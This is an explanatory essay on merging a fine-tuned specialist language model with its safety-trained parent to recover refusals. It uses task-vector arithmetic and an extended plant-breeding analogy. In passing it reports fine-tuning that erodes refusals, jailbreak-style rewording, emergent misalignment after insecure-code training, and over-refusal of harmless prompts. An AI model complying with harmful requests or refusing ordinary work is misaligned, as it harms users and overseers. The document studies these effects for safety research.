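# Whether safety and task skills can be separated when combining fine-tuned models

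## What is being combined, and what would count as separating safety from skill?

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained neural networks into a single model by arithmetic, with no further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea partly to 2018, when researchers found that averaging several snapshots from one training run gave a network that generalised better. Developers now use merging to pool the abilities of separate models with little computation, and some use it to undo damage from fine-tuning. For example, a company that trains a safety-trained chat model further on medical dialogues may end up with a model that is better at medicine but also more willing to explain how to rob a bank. Merging the new model with the old one might restore the refusals and keep the medical skill, or it might only trade some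 of one for some of the other. Safety and skill are entangled if no available change to the weights removes one without a comparable loss of the other.

### Weights, fine-tuning and the task vector

A language model computes the next word from a prompt by multiplying and adding with its weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, narrower dataset, changing the weights a little at each step. The safety-trained model before fine-tuning is the aligned parent, and the fine-tuned model is the specialist.

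Many specialists come as LoRA adapters rather than full sets of weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the parent's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 LoRA adapter expresses the change to that matrix as the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers. The product has the same shape as the original matrix and can be added directly to it, so the arithmetic of merging also works for adapters.

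That arithmetic rests on the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined as the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning. With θ for the full list of a model's weights:

τ = θ_specialist − θ_parent

Imagine a model with three weights. The parent has (0.50, −1.20, 2.00) and the specialist (0.80, −1.20, 1.60), so the task vector is (0.30, 0, −0.40). Adding all of it to the parent gives the specialist back. Adding a fraction λ gives a model on the straight line between them:

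θ_merged = θ_parent + λτ = (1 − λ)θ_parent + λθ_specialist

The right-hand form is the linear merge that *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) applied to aligned parents and their specialists. The mixing weight λ is the specialist's share, so λ = 0 gives the parent and λ = 1 gives the specialist. At λ = 0.5, the three-weight merge is (0.65, −1.20, 1.80). *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes this kind of merge as a common but little-studied way to recover general skills lost in fine-tuning.

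Task vectors from several specialists can also be added to one parent, as θ_parent + λ(τ₁ + τ₂). If a second specialist has the task vector (0.10, 0.50, 0.20), the merge with λ = 1 is (0.90, −0.70, 1.80). The third weight received −0.40 from the first specialist and +0.20 from the second. When adding such changes together makes the model lose one of its trained behaviours, the loss is called interference. Methods such as TIES and DARE try to limit interference by setting some entries of the task vectors to zero before merging. However, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that, of the methods it compared, only plain addition reliably produced a model better than every model that went into the merge.

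The task vector contains all the weight changes from fine-tuning, including those that made the model better at its task and any that made it less safe. Lowering λ shrinks all of these changes by the same factor. A linear merge can therefore separate skill from safety only if the two respond differently to λ. For example, at λ = 0.5 the model might already have most of the skill while its refusals have hardly weakened. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models behave this way.

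### Why a shared starting point matters

Nothing guarantees that a point halfway between two good sets of weights is itself any good. The usual check is to move along the straight line between two models and measure the loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. Song and Zheng define the loss barrier as the highest loss on the line minus the loss of the worse endpoint:

ΔL = max over α of L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − max(L(θ₁), L(θ₂))

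If the barrier is near zero, no blend does noticeably worse than the worse of the two models. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) measured this barrier for image classifiers in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*. They found no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, but clear barriers between models trained from random weights. The fine-tuned pairs were also closer together, with a distance of 178 on clip-art images, compared with 822 for the pairs trained from scratch.

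Distance matters because, for a smooth loss, the penalty for averaging two fully trained models is at most a constant times the squared distance between them. If the constant is the same for both pairs, this limit is about 21 times higher for the clip-art models trained from scratch. But distance is only part of the explanation. On chest X-rays, the two distances were much closer, at 200 and 255.

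The other part is the order of the neurons. For example, a toy network might have two hidden units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If the first unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 and the second's are both −1, the network returns whatever number it receives. Swapping the two units doesn't change the function, but averaging the original network with the swapped copy makes every weight zero, and so every output. Nothing makes two separately trained networks put their units in the same order, so a plain average mixes units that do different jobs. Fine-tuning from a common parent mostly keeps each unit in the role it had after pre-training.

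Two models trained from the same random starting weights can't always be averaged. Neyshabur and colleagues saw barriers between such runs. One reason, which Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect*, is that changing a single weight early in training sends two otherwise identical runs to different solutions. This sensitivity fades quickly, and pre-trained networks are orders of magnitude more stable. Even so, Kwok and colleagues found that stability varied greatly between tasks and that more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. Fine-tunes of one model can therefore usually, but not always, be averaged.

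Unrelated models can sometimes be averaged if they are aligned first. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) aligned pairs of models by reordering units and rotating internal coordinates, without changing what either model computes. Barriers then fell to nearly zero for language models with 160 million parameters and stayed small for models with billions. A parent and its own specialist don't need this alignment, which makes them about the easiest pair to merge. However, a low barrier on ordinary text is not evidence about refusals, which need to be tested separately.

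### What "safety" means in these experiments

Safety most often means refusing harmful requests. Researchers give the model a fixed set of such requests, and a second model judges each answer. The attack success rate is the number of answers judged unsafe divided by the number of requests, so a lower rate is safer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula on HEx-PHI, a widely used set of harmful instructions. The measured rate depends heavily on the judge. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had two judge models from different families sort answers into refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherent text. The judges agreed on whether an answer complied for 98.7% of the answers from LoRA fine-tunes. The category for incoherent text is useful because a merged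 model that produces gibberish doesn't comply with harmful requests either, and could otherwise be counted as safe.

Resistance to adversarial wording is a separate property. A model may refuse a blunt request but comply when the same request is put inside a role-play or a persuasive story. Testers measure this resistance with the same attack success rate, using reworded requests. SORRY-Bench has 440 plain unsafe instructions in 44 categories, plus versions reworded in different styles and with different persuasion techniques. Farn and colleagues left such "jailbreaks" out of their merging experiments, so their attack success rates cover only direct requests.

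A yes-or-no judge also doesn't measure how harmful an answer is. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, had GPT-4 score each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, added a toxicity score and found two models that had both "fulfilled" the same hate-speech prompt, one with an essentially harmless text and the other with a highly toxic one. The classifier that Farn and colleagues used gives no such grades, so a merge that went back to refusing mild requests but still helped with the worst ones could get the same attack success rate as a merge that did the reverse.

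The last is the absence of any broad harmful tendency. Fraser and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and the model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment. Testers detect it by asking ordinary questions and judging the answers. A test set made up only of harmful requests can miss it.

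All of these measures except the last reward a model for refusing, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's open model Llama-2-70b-chat fully refused 38% of the safe prompts under its original system prompt and partly refused another 21.6%. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) provides a set of 580 prompts and a companion test with longer conversations. Reporting both kinds of refusal takes little extra work. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), for example, reports that a model trained on a fixed refusal sentence refused 76.0% of unsafe prompts and 9.2% of safe ones.

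Skipping the check can invalidate an experiment. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trained models towards refusal as a control and found that a model that refuses everything passes every safety metric the paper reported. It recorded the control as unresolved.

### How harmless fine-tuning erodes refusals

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass each on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and measured the share of answers that received the worst score, 5 out of 5. That share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

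Fine-tuning on harmless data can still make newer models less safe. Cao and colleagues did 138 fine-tuning runs on harmless data, using eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the runs. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After LoRA training on general instruction data, it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the dataset and random seed. After full fine-tuning on the same kind of data, it complied with 53% to 84%.

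How much safety a model loses depends a good deal on the kind of fine-tuning data, but the evidence conflicts. In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, training on maths word problems (the GSM8K dataset) or medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where maths training raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Yet *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, a model that kept refusing after training on the same dataset in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The difference presumably comes from the training recipe or the safety test, since the model and dataset were the same. A model specialised narrowly in maths may need no safety repair, but it has to be tested to find out.

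When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on its own answers to the training questions, harmfulness rose far less than with the human-written answers. So the new content causes most of the increase, and the process of fine-tuning causes little. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to each parent model's internal states and applied it unchanged to the specialists. At the end of the request, the classifier still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in all 138 specialists, including those that complied with most harmful requests. The separation shrank only at the last position before the answer begins. This is mildly encouraging for merging, since the specialists still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests. However, Cao and colleagues caution that a classifier can detect a signal that the model doesn't use.

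### Two scores for a merge

Two ratios make it possible to compare merges across tasks and models. Skill retention is the share of the specialist's gain that the merge keeps, measured on the task:

skill retention = (merged − parent) / (specialist − parent)

Safety recovery is the share of the lost safety that the merge wins back, measured on attack success rate:

safety recovery = (specialist − merged) / (specialist − parent)

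The parent scores 0 on retention and 1 on recovery, while the specialist scores 1 on retention and 0 on recovery. Subtracting the parent's accuracy makes retention stricter than the normalised accuracy of Ilharco and colleagues, which divides the merge's accuracy by the specialist's. If the parent's accuracy is 60%, the specialist's 70% and the merge's 63%, normalised accuracy is 0.90, but skill retention is 0.30.

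The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Maths accuracy | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | Skill retention | Safety recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 40% | 2% | 6% | 0 | 1 |
| Specialist | 70% | 42% | 3% | 1 | 0 |
| Merge A | 64% | 10% | 7% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Merge B | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.33 | 1.05 |
| Merge C | 67% | 2% | 60% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

For merge A, retention is (64 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.80 and recovery is (42 − 10) / (42 − 2) = 0.80. These scores can be compared with those of a service that keeps both original models and picks one by coin toss for each request. It would score 0.5 on both measures without separating safety from skill, and a weighted coin would give any other pair of scores that adds up to 1. To show separation, a merge's two scores must add up to more than 1. Full separation would put both at or close to 1.

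Merge B refuses everything. It more than recovers the parent's safety, because it refuses even the few harmful requests that the parent answered, but it is useless, as its skill retention score shows. The problem with merge C is harder to detect, because it answers maths questions but refuses most other prompts that contain an alarming word. It beats merge A on both safety recovery and skill retention, and only the over-refusal column shows the problem. A claim of separation therefore needs to report safety recovery, skill retention and over-refusal.

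It also needs a specialist that lost some safety during fine-tuning, because safety recovery is calculated by dividing by that loss. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, one of the maths or medical fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B had 1.4% harmful compliance, against 0.7% for the parent. On their 288 test requests that is four answers against two, so a single changed answer would move safety recovery by 0.5. The measure is steadier when the loss is larger, but still noisy. Across three random seeds for the same model and dataset, harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26, which can make a mediocre merge look impressive if the researchers trained the specialist only once.

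## What do plant breeders know about traits that are inherited together, and does it carry over to models?

A specialist model that gained a skill but lost some of its refusals is much like a wheat plant that resists a fungus but yields badly. A breeder wants to keep the resistance and get rid of the low yield, and geneticists can estimate fairly precisely how much work that takes. The amount depends on whether the two traits occur together because of linkage or pleiotropy, since crossing plants can undo only linkage.

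### Linkage, pleiotropy and the genetic correlation

A gene is a stretch of DNA at a fixed place on a chromosome, and an allele is one version of a gene. Plants usually have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. When a plant makes pollen or egg cells, the two copies swap sections at a few random points, called crossovers, and each cell receives one of the resulting mixtures. Alleles from the same parent stay together half the time if their genes are on different chromosomes, but nearly always if the genes are close together on one chromosome, because a crossover rarely falls in the short stretch between them.

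Linkage is the tendency of alleles of different genes to be inherited together. The recombination fraction, r, is the share of pollen or egg cells in which two such alleles have separated. It ranges from 0 for genes that never separate to 0.5 for unlinked genes. Breeders measure distance along a chromosome in centimorgans (cM), and over short distances 1 cM corresponds to r = 0.01.

Pleiotropy means a single gene affects two or more traits. For example, an allele that makes leaves hairier might deter insects and also slow the plant's growth. Crossover can't separate these effects because they come from the same stretch of DNA.

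Observing that two traits occur together doesn't show why they do. The University of New England's lecture notes, *Genetic Correlation Genotype by Environment Interaction*, give the example of sheep with finer fleeces, which produce less wool. The cause could be pleiotropy, tight linkage, or an environment that affects both traits. Breeders care most about the genetic correlation, r_G, which excludes environmental effects. It is the correlation between the breeding values of two traits, where a plant's breeding value is the part of a trait that it passes on to its offspring on average.

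Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, shows why the difference matters. Suppose a breeder picks parents that are 10 units above average in trait X, and half of the variation in X is heritable. The offspring will then be about 5 units above average. The same parents happen to be 5 units above average in trait Y, which has a heritability of 0.3. It is tempting to expect a gain of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units in Y. In fact Y may rise, fall or stay put, depending on the genetic correlation. The formula for this correlated response is:

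CR_Y = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_PY

- CR_Y is the change in the average of Y in the next generation when the breeder selects only on X.
- i is the selection intensity: how far the chosen parents are above the population's average in X, in standard deviations.
- h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities. A trait's heritability is the share of its variance that comes from breeding values.
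- r_G is the genetic correlation between X and Y.
- σ_PY is the standard deviation of Y as measured in the field.

Selection raises the breeding value of X by i · h_X · σ_AX, where σ_AX is the standard deviation of those breeding values. Each unit of gain in X changes Y by r_G · σ_AY / σ_AX units. Multiplying these two expressions cancels σ_AX, and replacing σ_AY with h_Y · σ_PY gives the formula.

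In an invented example, a wheat breeder selects only for protein and keeps the 20% of plants with the most of it, so i is about 1.4. The heritabilities are 0.49 for protein and 0.36 for yield, the genetic correlation is −0.5, and the standard deviation of yield is 10 bushels per acre. Yield then changes by 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 × (−0.5) × 10, or about −2.9 bushels per acre.

Selecting on both traits at once helps separate them, unless their genetic correlation is perfect. Walsh writes the response to selection on several traits as R = Gβ, where G is the matrix of genetic variances and covariances and β is the strength of selection on each trait. Suppose both variances are 1 and the breeder selects equally strongly for more X and less Y, so β = (1, −1). With no genetic correlation, the response is (1, −1). With a correlation of 0.7, it is (0.3, −0.3), so both traits still change in the intended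 direction, but more slowly. With a correlation of 1, it is (0, 0), and selection cannot separate the traits, which is the breeder's version of entanglement.

The correlated response in the next generation is the same whether r_G comes from linkage or from pleiotropy. Over later generations, crossovers keep breaking up linked combinations, so a correlation due to linkage fades while one due to pleiotropy stays.

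### The arithmetic of backcrossing

Breeders usually move a single gene by backcrossing. They cross a donor that has a useful gene, often a wild relative, with the variety they want to improve, called the recurrent parent. They cross the offspring with the recurrent parent again, pick the plants that carry the gene, and repeat. *Marker Assisted Backcrossing*, by Lübberstedt, Beavis and Suza, describes the goal as a line that contains the new allele and is as good as the recurrent parent in every other important trait.

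Each backcross halves the donor's expected share of the DNA that isn't linked to the target gene. The first cross gives plants that are half donor, so the expected share is (1/2)^(t+1) after t backcrosses, or 0.8% after six.

DNA next to the target gene disappears much more slowly, because it is on the chromosome the breeder keeps selecting. If a harmful gene is at recombination fraction r from the target, its chance of staying attached is 1 − r through one generation and (1 − r)^t through t generations. At r = 0.05 and t = 6, that is 0.95^6, or about 74%.

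| Backcrosses | Donor share of unlinked DNA | Chance that a harmful gene is still attached, r = 0.05 | The same, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 86% | 97% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 74% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 60% | 90% |

Breeders use the term linkage drag for the unwanted effects of genes that lie close to a desired gene and are inherited with it. The Integrated Breeding Platform's *Breaking linkage drag* gives the example of a stretch of DNA that raises yield but lies near another that makes seed fall to the ground before harvest. To separate the two, breeders produce another generation and search for a plant in which a crossover occurred between them.

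How many plants that takes follows from the chance of finding none. If each plant has a chance p of being the one the breeder wants, the chance that n plants include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this to q and solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

For a 95% chance of finding at least one recombinant at r = 0.05, a breeder needs 59 plants that carry the target gene. Only about half of the seedlings carry it, so the breeder needs roughly 120 seedlings. That is a modest number for a single generation, and screening them is likely to separate the harmful gene from the target gene, which six generations of blind backcrossing usually fail to do. If the harmful gene is much closer to the target, at r = 0.001, the breeder needs about 3,000 carriers.

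### Selecting with markers

A search like this is practical only if the breeder can recognise a recombinant without growing every plant to maturity. Marker-assisted selection does this by testing a small piece of seedling leaf for DNA markers, which are short, variable sequences at known positions on the chromosomes. Lübberstedt and colleagues divide the work into three steps, which the breeder repeats in each generation.

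The breeder starts by selecting for the target gene, ideally with a marker inside the gene itself. A marker beside the gene is less reliable. If the recombination fraction between marker and gene is 5%, then 5% of the plants chosen by the marker lack the gene. Using one marker on each side greatly reduces this risk, because a plant with both markers can lack the gene only if a crossover occurred on each side of it.

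The breeder then looks among the carriers for recombinants close to the target. These plants have the donor's allele at the target and the recurrent parent's allele at a marker next to it. With markers 5 cM away on each side, the breeder needs 4,066 plants for a 99% chance of finding one with crossovers on both sides in a single generation. Getting one crossover in one generation and the other in the next takes 100 plants and then 192.

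Finally, the breeder selects across the rest of the genome, picking the plants with the least donor DNA. By chance, some plants have much less of it than the average for their generation, and the breeder can use markers to find them.

Lübberstedt and colleagues summarise simulations in which Frisch and colleagues tested these steps on a model of the maize genome. When breeders selected only for the target gene, plants had an average of 1.8% donor DNA after six backcrosses, more than twice the 0.8% expected without that selection. Selecting with markers produced plants with about 97% of their DNA from the recurrent parent after three backcrosses, compared with about six without markers. Reaching that level took about 1,500 marker tests with all three steps and 3,300 with a scheme that skipped the search for recombinants beside the gene.

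Breeders first have to find the markers, which is often most of the work. According to Wageningen University & Research's *Marker-assisted selection in breeding programs*, breeders have used populations of more than 1,000 plants to find a marker within 1 cM of a gene. A marker that works in one cross may fail in another because the same marker allele can occur beside a different version of the gene, so breeders test each marker again in the plants they want to use it on.

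### Tomatoes, rice and maize

The best measurements of linkage drag come from tomatoes. Breeders had used repeated backcrossing to move Tm-2, a gene for resistance to tobacco mosaic virus, from a wild species into several cultivated varieties. Young and Tanksley (1989), in *RFLP analysis of the size of chromosomal segments retained around the Tm-2*, used a dense marker map to measure how much wild DNA had come with the gene. The segments ranged from about 4 cM to over 51 cM, and the longest included the whole short arm of chromosome 9.

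Segments of that length aren't surprising. If crossovers fall at random and the chromosome is long enough, the nearest one on each side of the gene is on average 100/t cM away after t backcrosses, or about 17 cM after six. Crossovers are also extremely rare near the centromere, the chromosome's attachment point during cell division, and *Evidence of cryptic introgression in tomato* describes the Tm-2 locus as very close to it.

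Young and Tanksley also tested stored seed from intermediate generations of two breeding programmes. The breeders had seldom chosen the plants with a useful crossover near the gene, because they could not see the crossovers. Young and Tanksley estimated that two generations of selection with markers could shorten the segment as much as 100 generations without them. By the formula above, 100 generations would leave about 1 cM on each side of the gene.

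The flood-tolerance gene Sub1 caused less trouble. It helps rice survive longer under water, and breeders have used markers to add it to varieties that farmers already liked. *Pseudo-backcrossing design for rapidly pyramiding multiple traits into a preferential rice variety* compared linkage drag around five rice genes, including Sub1. Only Xa21, a gene for resistance to bacterial blight, had large and persistent drag. The size of the target gene made no difference. Breeders therefore have to measure drag gene by gene, even within one crop.

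In opaque-2 maize the problem is pleiotropy. Ordinary maize protein is poor in lysine, an amino acid that people have to get from food. The opaque-2 mutation reduces the zeins, storage proteins that contain almost no lysine, so that other proteins make up more of the kernel. But zeins also help to make kernels hard, so opaque-2 kernels are soft and chalky, and they break and rot more easily. Backcrossing couldn't remove the softness, because the same mutation improved the protein and softened the kernels. Breeders eventually produced quality protein maize by selecting modifier genes elsewhere in the genome that make the kernel hard again while preserving much of the gain in lysine.

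I think the maize case is the most instructive of the three for understanding models. When one gene has two effects (pleiotropy), recombination can't separate them, but a breeder can still get both good traits if another gene offsets the bad effect.

### When an allele's effect depends on other genes

Epistasis, which the discussion so far has left out, occurs when an allele's effect depends on which alleles the plant has at other genes. In its strongest form, sign epistasis, an allele helps in one genetic background and harms in another. Crossing two excellent varieties may then produce poor offspring, because it breaks up combinations of alleles that worked well in each parent.

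Tessele, Morris and colleagues looked for sign epistasis in a Kansas wheat breeding programme where some elite lines had turned out to be bad parents (*Interchromosomal Linkage Disequilibrium Analysis Reveals Strong Indications of Sign Epistasis in Wheat*, 2025). They searched 25 families for pairs of regions on different chromosomes that occurred together far more often than chance would allow, and found 19 candidates. After checking these in other families and in ten years of breeding records, they attributed 11 to chance. The other eight remain possible cases of sign epistasis. They suggest that epistasis could explain the bad parents, but are far from showing that it does.

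### Matching breeding terms to models

*Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares repeated merging to selective breeding, with developers choosing which models to combine in each generation. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) includes a table of matches between population genetics and groups of models, with the evidence for each. That table has no entry for linkage drag, pleiotropy or ordinary backcrossing. Rows marked "inference" in the table below are analogies drawn from the definitions, and neither paper tested them.

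| Plant breeding | Models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination | Merging | Gilestro, with experiments |
| Choosing parents | Choosing which models to merge | Hu and colleagues |
| Inbreeding | Merging models that are nearly alike | Hu and colleagues |
| Epistasis | Skills that depend on one another | Gilestro, in simulation only |
| Recurrent parent | Aligned parent | Inference |
| Donor | Specialist | Inference |
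| Target gene | Weight changes that produce the skill | Inference |
| Linkage drag | Weight changes that weaken refusals and add nothing to the skill | Inference |
| Pleiotropy | A weight change that adds skill and weakens refusals | Inference |
| Backcross | A further merge with the aligned parent | Inference; Gilestro compares merging with an ancestor to a seed bank |
| Marker | A measurable sign of where the skill or the harm is in the weights | Inference |
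| Recombinant | A merge with the skill and without the harm | Inference |

The comparison fails in several places, first because models have no chromosomes and no crossovers. A harmful gene 5 cM from the target is hard to remove because plants pass on their chromosomes in long pieces. Nothing ties a weight to its neighbours in this way, so anyone who has both files can copy one weight from the specialist and the next from the parent. If a harmful change adds nothing to the skill, a developer who knows where it is can delete it. Finding it is the hard part, so breeders' work on finding markers carries over better than their crossing does.

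Averaging is also a poor imitation of inheritance. Merging a specialist half and half with its aligned parent gives λ = 1/2. Merging the result with the parent again gives 1/4, and after t such "backcrosses" λ is (1/2)^(t+1), the same formula as for donor DNA. In a plant, however, the target gene isn't halved. A seedling inherits either the whole gene or none of it, and the breeder throws away the seedlings without it. In a merge, the changes behind the skill shrink along with everything else. Six backcrosses leave 1/128 of the whole task vector, so they produce the same model as a single merge with λ = 1/128.

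Gilestro compares this dilution to blending inheritance, the view that offspring are averages of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin's theory on the grounds that blending would halve a rare useful trait at every cross, so it would soon vanish. Gilestro adds that the comparison is only an analogy for weights, since averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their outputs.

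On the other hand, model developers can multiply a weight change by any number or subtract it, whereas breeders can give a plant only zero, one or two copies of an allele. Subtraction can remove a change without any crossing, or even push a weight past the parent's value.

A merge also lacks the chance variation that breeding depends on. Fifty-nine seedlings from one cross are all different, but merging the same two models with the same λ gives the same result every time, so a developer who wants variety has to change the recipe. r_G is also a property of a population, so a single specialist doesn't have one. Estimating something like it would require testing many specialists for both skill and safety. Gilestro writes that nobody yet has a way to measure how entangled two real skills are.

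Breeders' caution about small samples carries over to models, with some care. A breeder who examines 20 carriers at r = 0.05 will find no recombinant 36% of the time, and would be wrong to conclude that the two traits come from one gene. Even finding no recombinant among 59 carriers only makes it likely that r is below 0.05. Similarly, a few merges that failed to separate safety from skill are weak evidence that the two are entangled, because those merges may only have used the wrong recipes.

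### A model with two weights

A model with only two weights, x and y, can illustrate what linkage drag and pleiotropy mean for models. Both weights are 0 in the aligned parent, and fine-tuning moves them to (1, −0.5). Since the parent's weights are 0, the task vector is also (1, −0.5). If harm is defined as −y, the parent's harm is 0 and the fine-tuned specialist's is 0.5.

Suppose first that skill is x. The specialist's skill is 1, and deleting the change to y leaves (1, 0), where skill is still 1 and harm is 0. The harmful change was drag, because removing it did not reduce skill.

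Now suppose skill is x − y. The specialist's skill is then 1.5, and deleting the change to y lowers it to 1. Removing the harm also removes a third of the skill, because the change to y contributed to both.

| Weights | Skill if it is x | Skill if it is x − y | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist (1, −0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear merge, λ = 0.5 (0.5, −0.25) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Change to y deleted (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
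| Change to y deleted, x raised (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The linear merge halves both skill and harm under either definition of skill, so its skill retention and safety recovery are both 0.5. Picking one of the two models at random would give the same scores on average. Deleting the change to y does better even in the second case, with a retention of 0.67 and a recovery of 1.

The last row of the table corresponds to the modifier genes in maize. Raising x makes up for the skill lost with y, so the model ends up with all of its skill and no harm. Neither the parent nor the specialist has an x of 1.5, so x has to be raised some other way, for example by scaling up the specialist's change to x or adding another specialist's.

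Skill and harm are therefore only partly entangled even when y affects both. They would be fully entangled if the skill depended on the weights in the same way as the harm, for example if the skill equaled −y. Removing the harm would then remove all of the skill, and changing x wouldn't restore it. When skill and harm are both weighted sums of the weights, they are fully entangled only if one is a positive multiple of the other, which corresponds to a genetic correlation of 1 in breeding.

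Real models aren't simple sums, because the effect of one change can depend on another, as in epistasis. Suppose skill is still x but harm is −xy, so both changes are needed to produce any harm. The specialist's harm is still 0.5. At λ = 0.5, skill falls to half its original value, but harm falls to a quarter of its original value, or 0.125. Retention is 0.5 and recovery is 0.75, for a total of 1.25. A plain linear merge has achieved some separation without anyone knowing what each weight does.

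The interaction can just as easily work the other way. If skill is −xy and harm is −y, the same merge keeps a quarter of the skill and half of the harm, and the two scores add up to only 0.75. Methods that select layers or individual weights look for the equivalent of y in a real model instead of relying on such interactions.

### Kinship between models

Breeders also track how closely two plants are related, because crossing close relatives for many generations weakens the offspring. Hu and colleagues propose a similar measure for models, called model kinship, which is the similarity between two models' weight changes from the same pre-trained model. One version uses the cosine of the angle between the changes, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the changes (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5) have a kinship of 0.6.

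They compared kinship with merge gain, which is the merged model's average score minus the average of its parents' scores. In public merges of models based on Mistral-7B, the cosine and Pearson versions of kinship had correlations of −0.45 to −0.50 with merge gain, just short of statistical significance. The correlations with the absolute size of the gain were stronger, at −0.59 to −0.66. Kinship is thus a better guide to how much a merge will change the scores than to whether it will improve them.

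Hu and colleagues then used kinship to choose merges. They started with three versions of Mistral-7B and repeatedly merged the best-scoring models. The best average score on three tests (commonsense reasoning, maths and truthfulness) rose from 66.28 to 68.72 after two generations and then stopped improving. When they also merged the best model with the candidate least related to it in each generation, the average reached 69.13 by the fifth. This 0.41-point improvement is small, and none of the tests measures refusals.

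This advice to look for distant relatives suits a developer who wants new combinations of skills. Repairing a specialist is more like backcrossing, a form of deliberate inbreeding in which the breeder returns to the same parent each time because it already has nearly everything the new variety needs. Gilestro's experiments give some support for using close relatives with models too, since merging with an ancestor preserved much more accuracy than merging with a contemporary from another line.

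A more serious limitation for safety is that kinship can't show whether removing harm will also reduce skill. In the example with two weights, the specialist's task vector was (1, −0.5) whether skill was x or x − y, so any measure calculated from the weight changes alone has the same value in both cases. Yet removing the harm left skill unchanged in one case and reduced it by a third in the other. To tell the cases apart, a developer has to change the weights and test what the model does.

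## When do two sets of weight changes add up without damaging each other?

Two task vectors can be added without damaging each other if each one changes the model's answers only on its own task. Suppose a developer adds a maths vector and a translation vector to the same parent model. The merged model should do maths exactly as if it had only the maths vector, translate as if it had only the translation vector, and behave like the parent on everything else. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, named this property weight disentanglement and argued that adding task vectors works only to the extent that a model has this property.

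### Weight disentanglement

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on an input x, and θ₀ for the weights that both specialists started from. The model is disentangled for the task vectors τ₁ and τ₂ if the following holds for all the scaling factors α₁ and α₂ that the developer might use:

| Input x | f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) equals |
|---|---|
| From task 1 | f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) |
| From task 2 | f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) |
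| From neither task | f(x; θ₀) |

A model can satisfy the definition and still do badly at both tasks. The definition also assumes that the tasks have no inputs in common, which limits its use for safety. For example, it doesn't cover a question about lethal drug doses, which is an input for both medical skill and refusal.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured departures from this ideal with a disentanglement error. For each of two tasks, they measured the share of inputs on which the model's prediction changed when they added the other task's vector, then added the two shares. If the translation vector changes 3% of the maths answers and the maths vector changes 5% of the translations, the error is 0.08. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the error was small near θ₀ and grew once both scaling factors were above 1. This explains why the best scaling factor for a sum of task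 vectors is usually below 1.

They also tested an older explanation, that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the output is almost a linear function of them. They replaced one CLIP model with its linear approximation and added the same eight task vectors. Average accuracy over the eight image tasks was 57.1%, compared with 71.4% for the original model, so the non-linear part of the network contributes a good deal to accuracy. But the task vectors interfered with each other less in the linear version. When they fine-tuned the linear version itself and merged the results, average accuracy was 76.5%.

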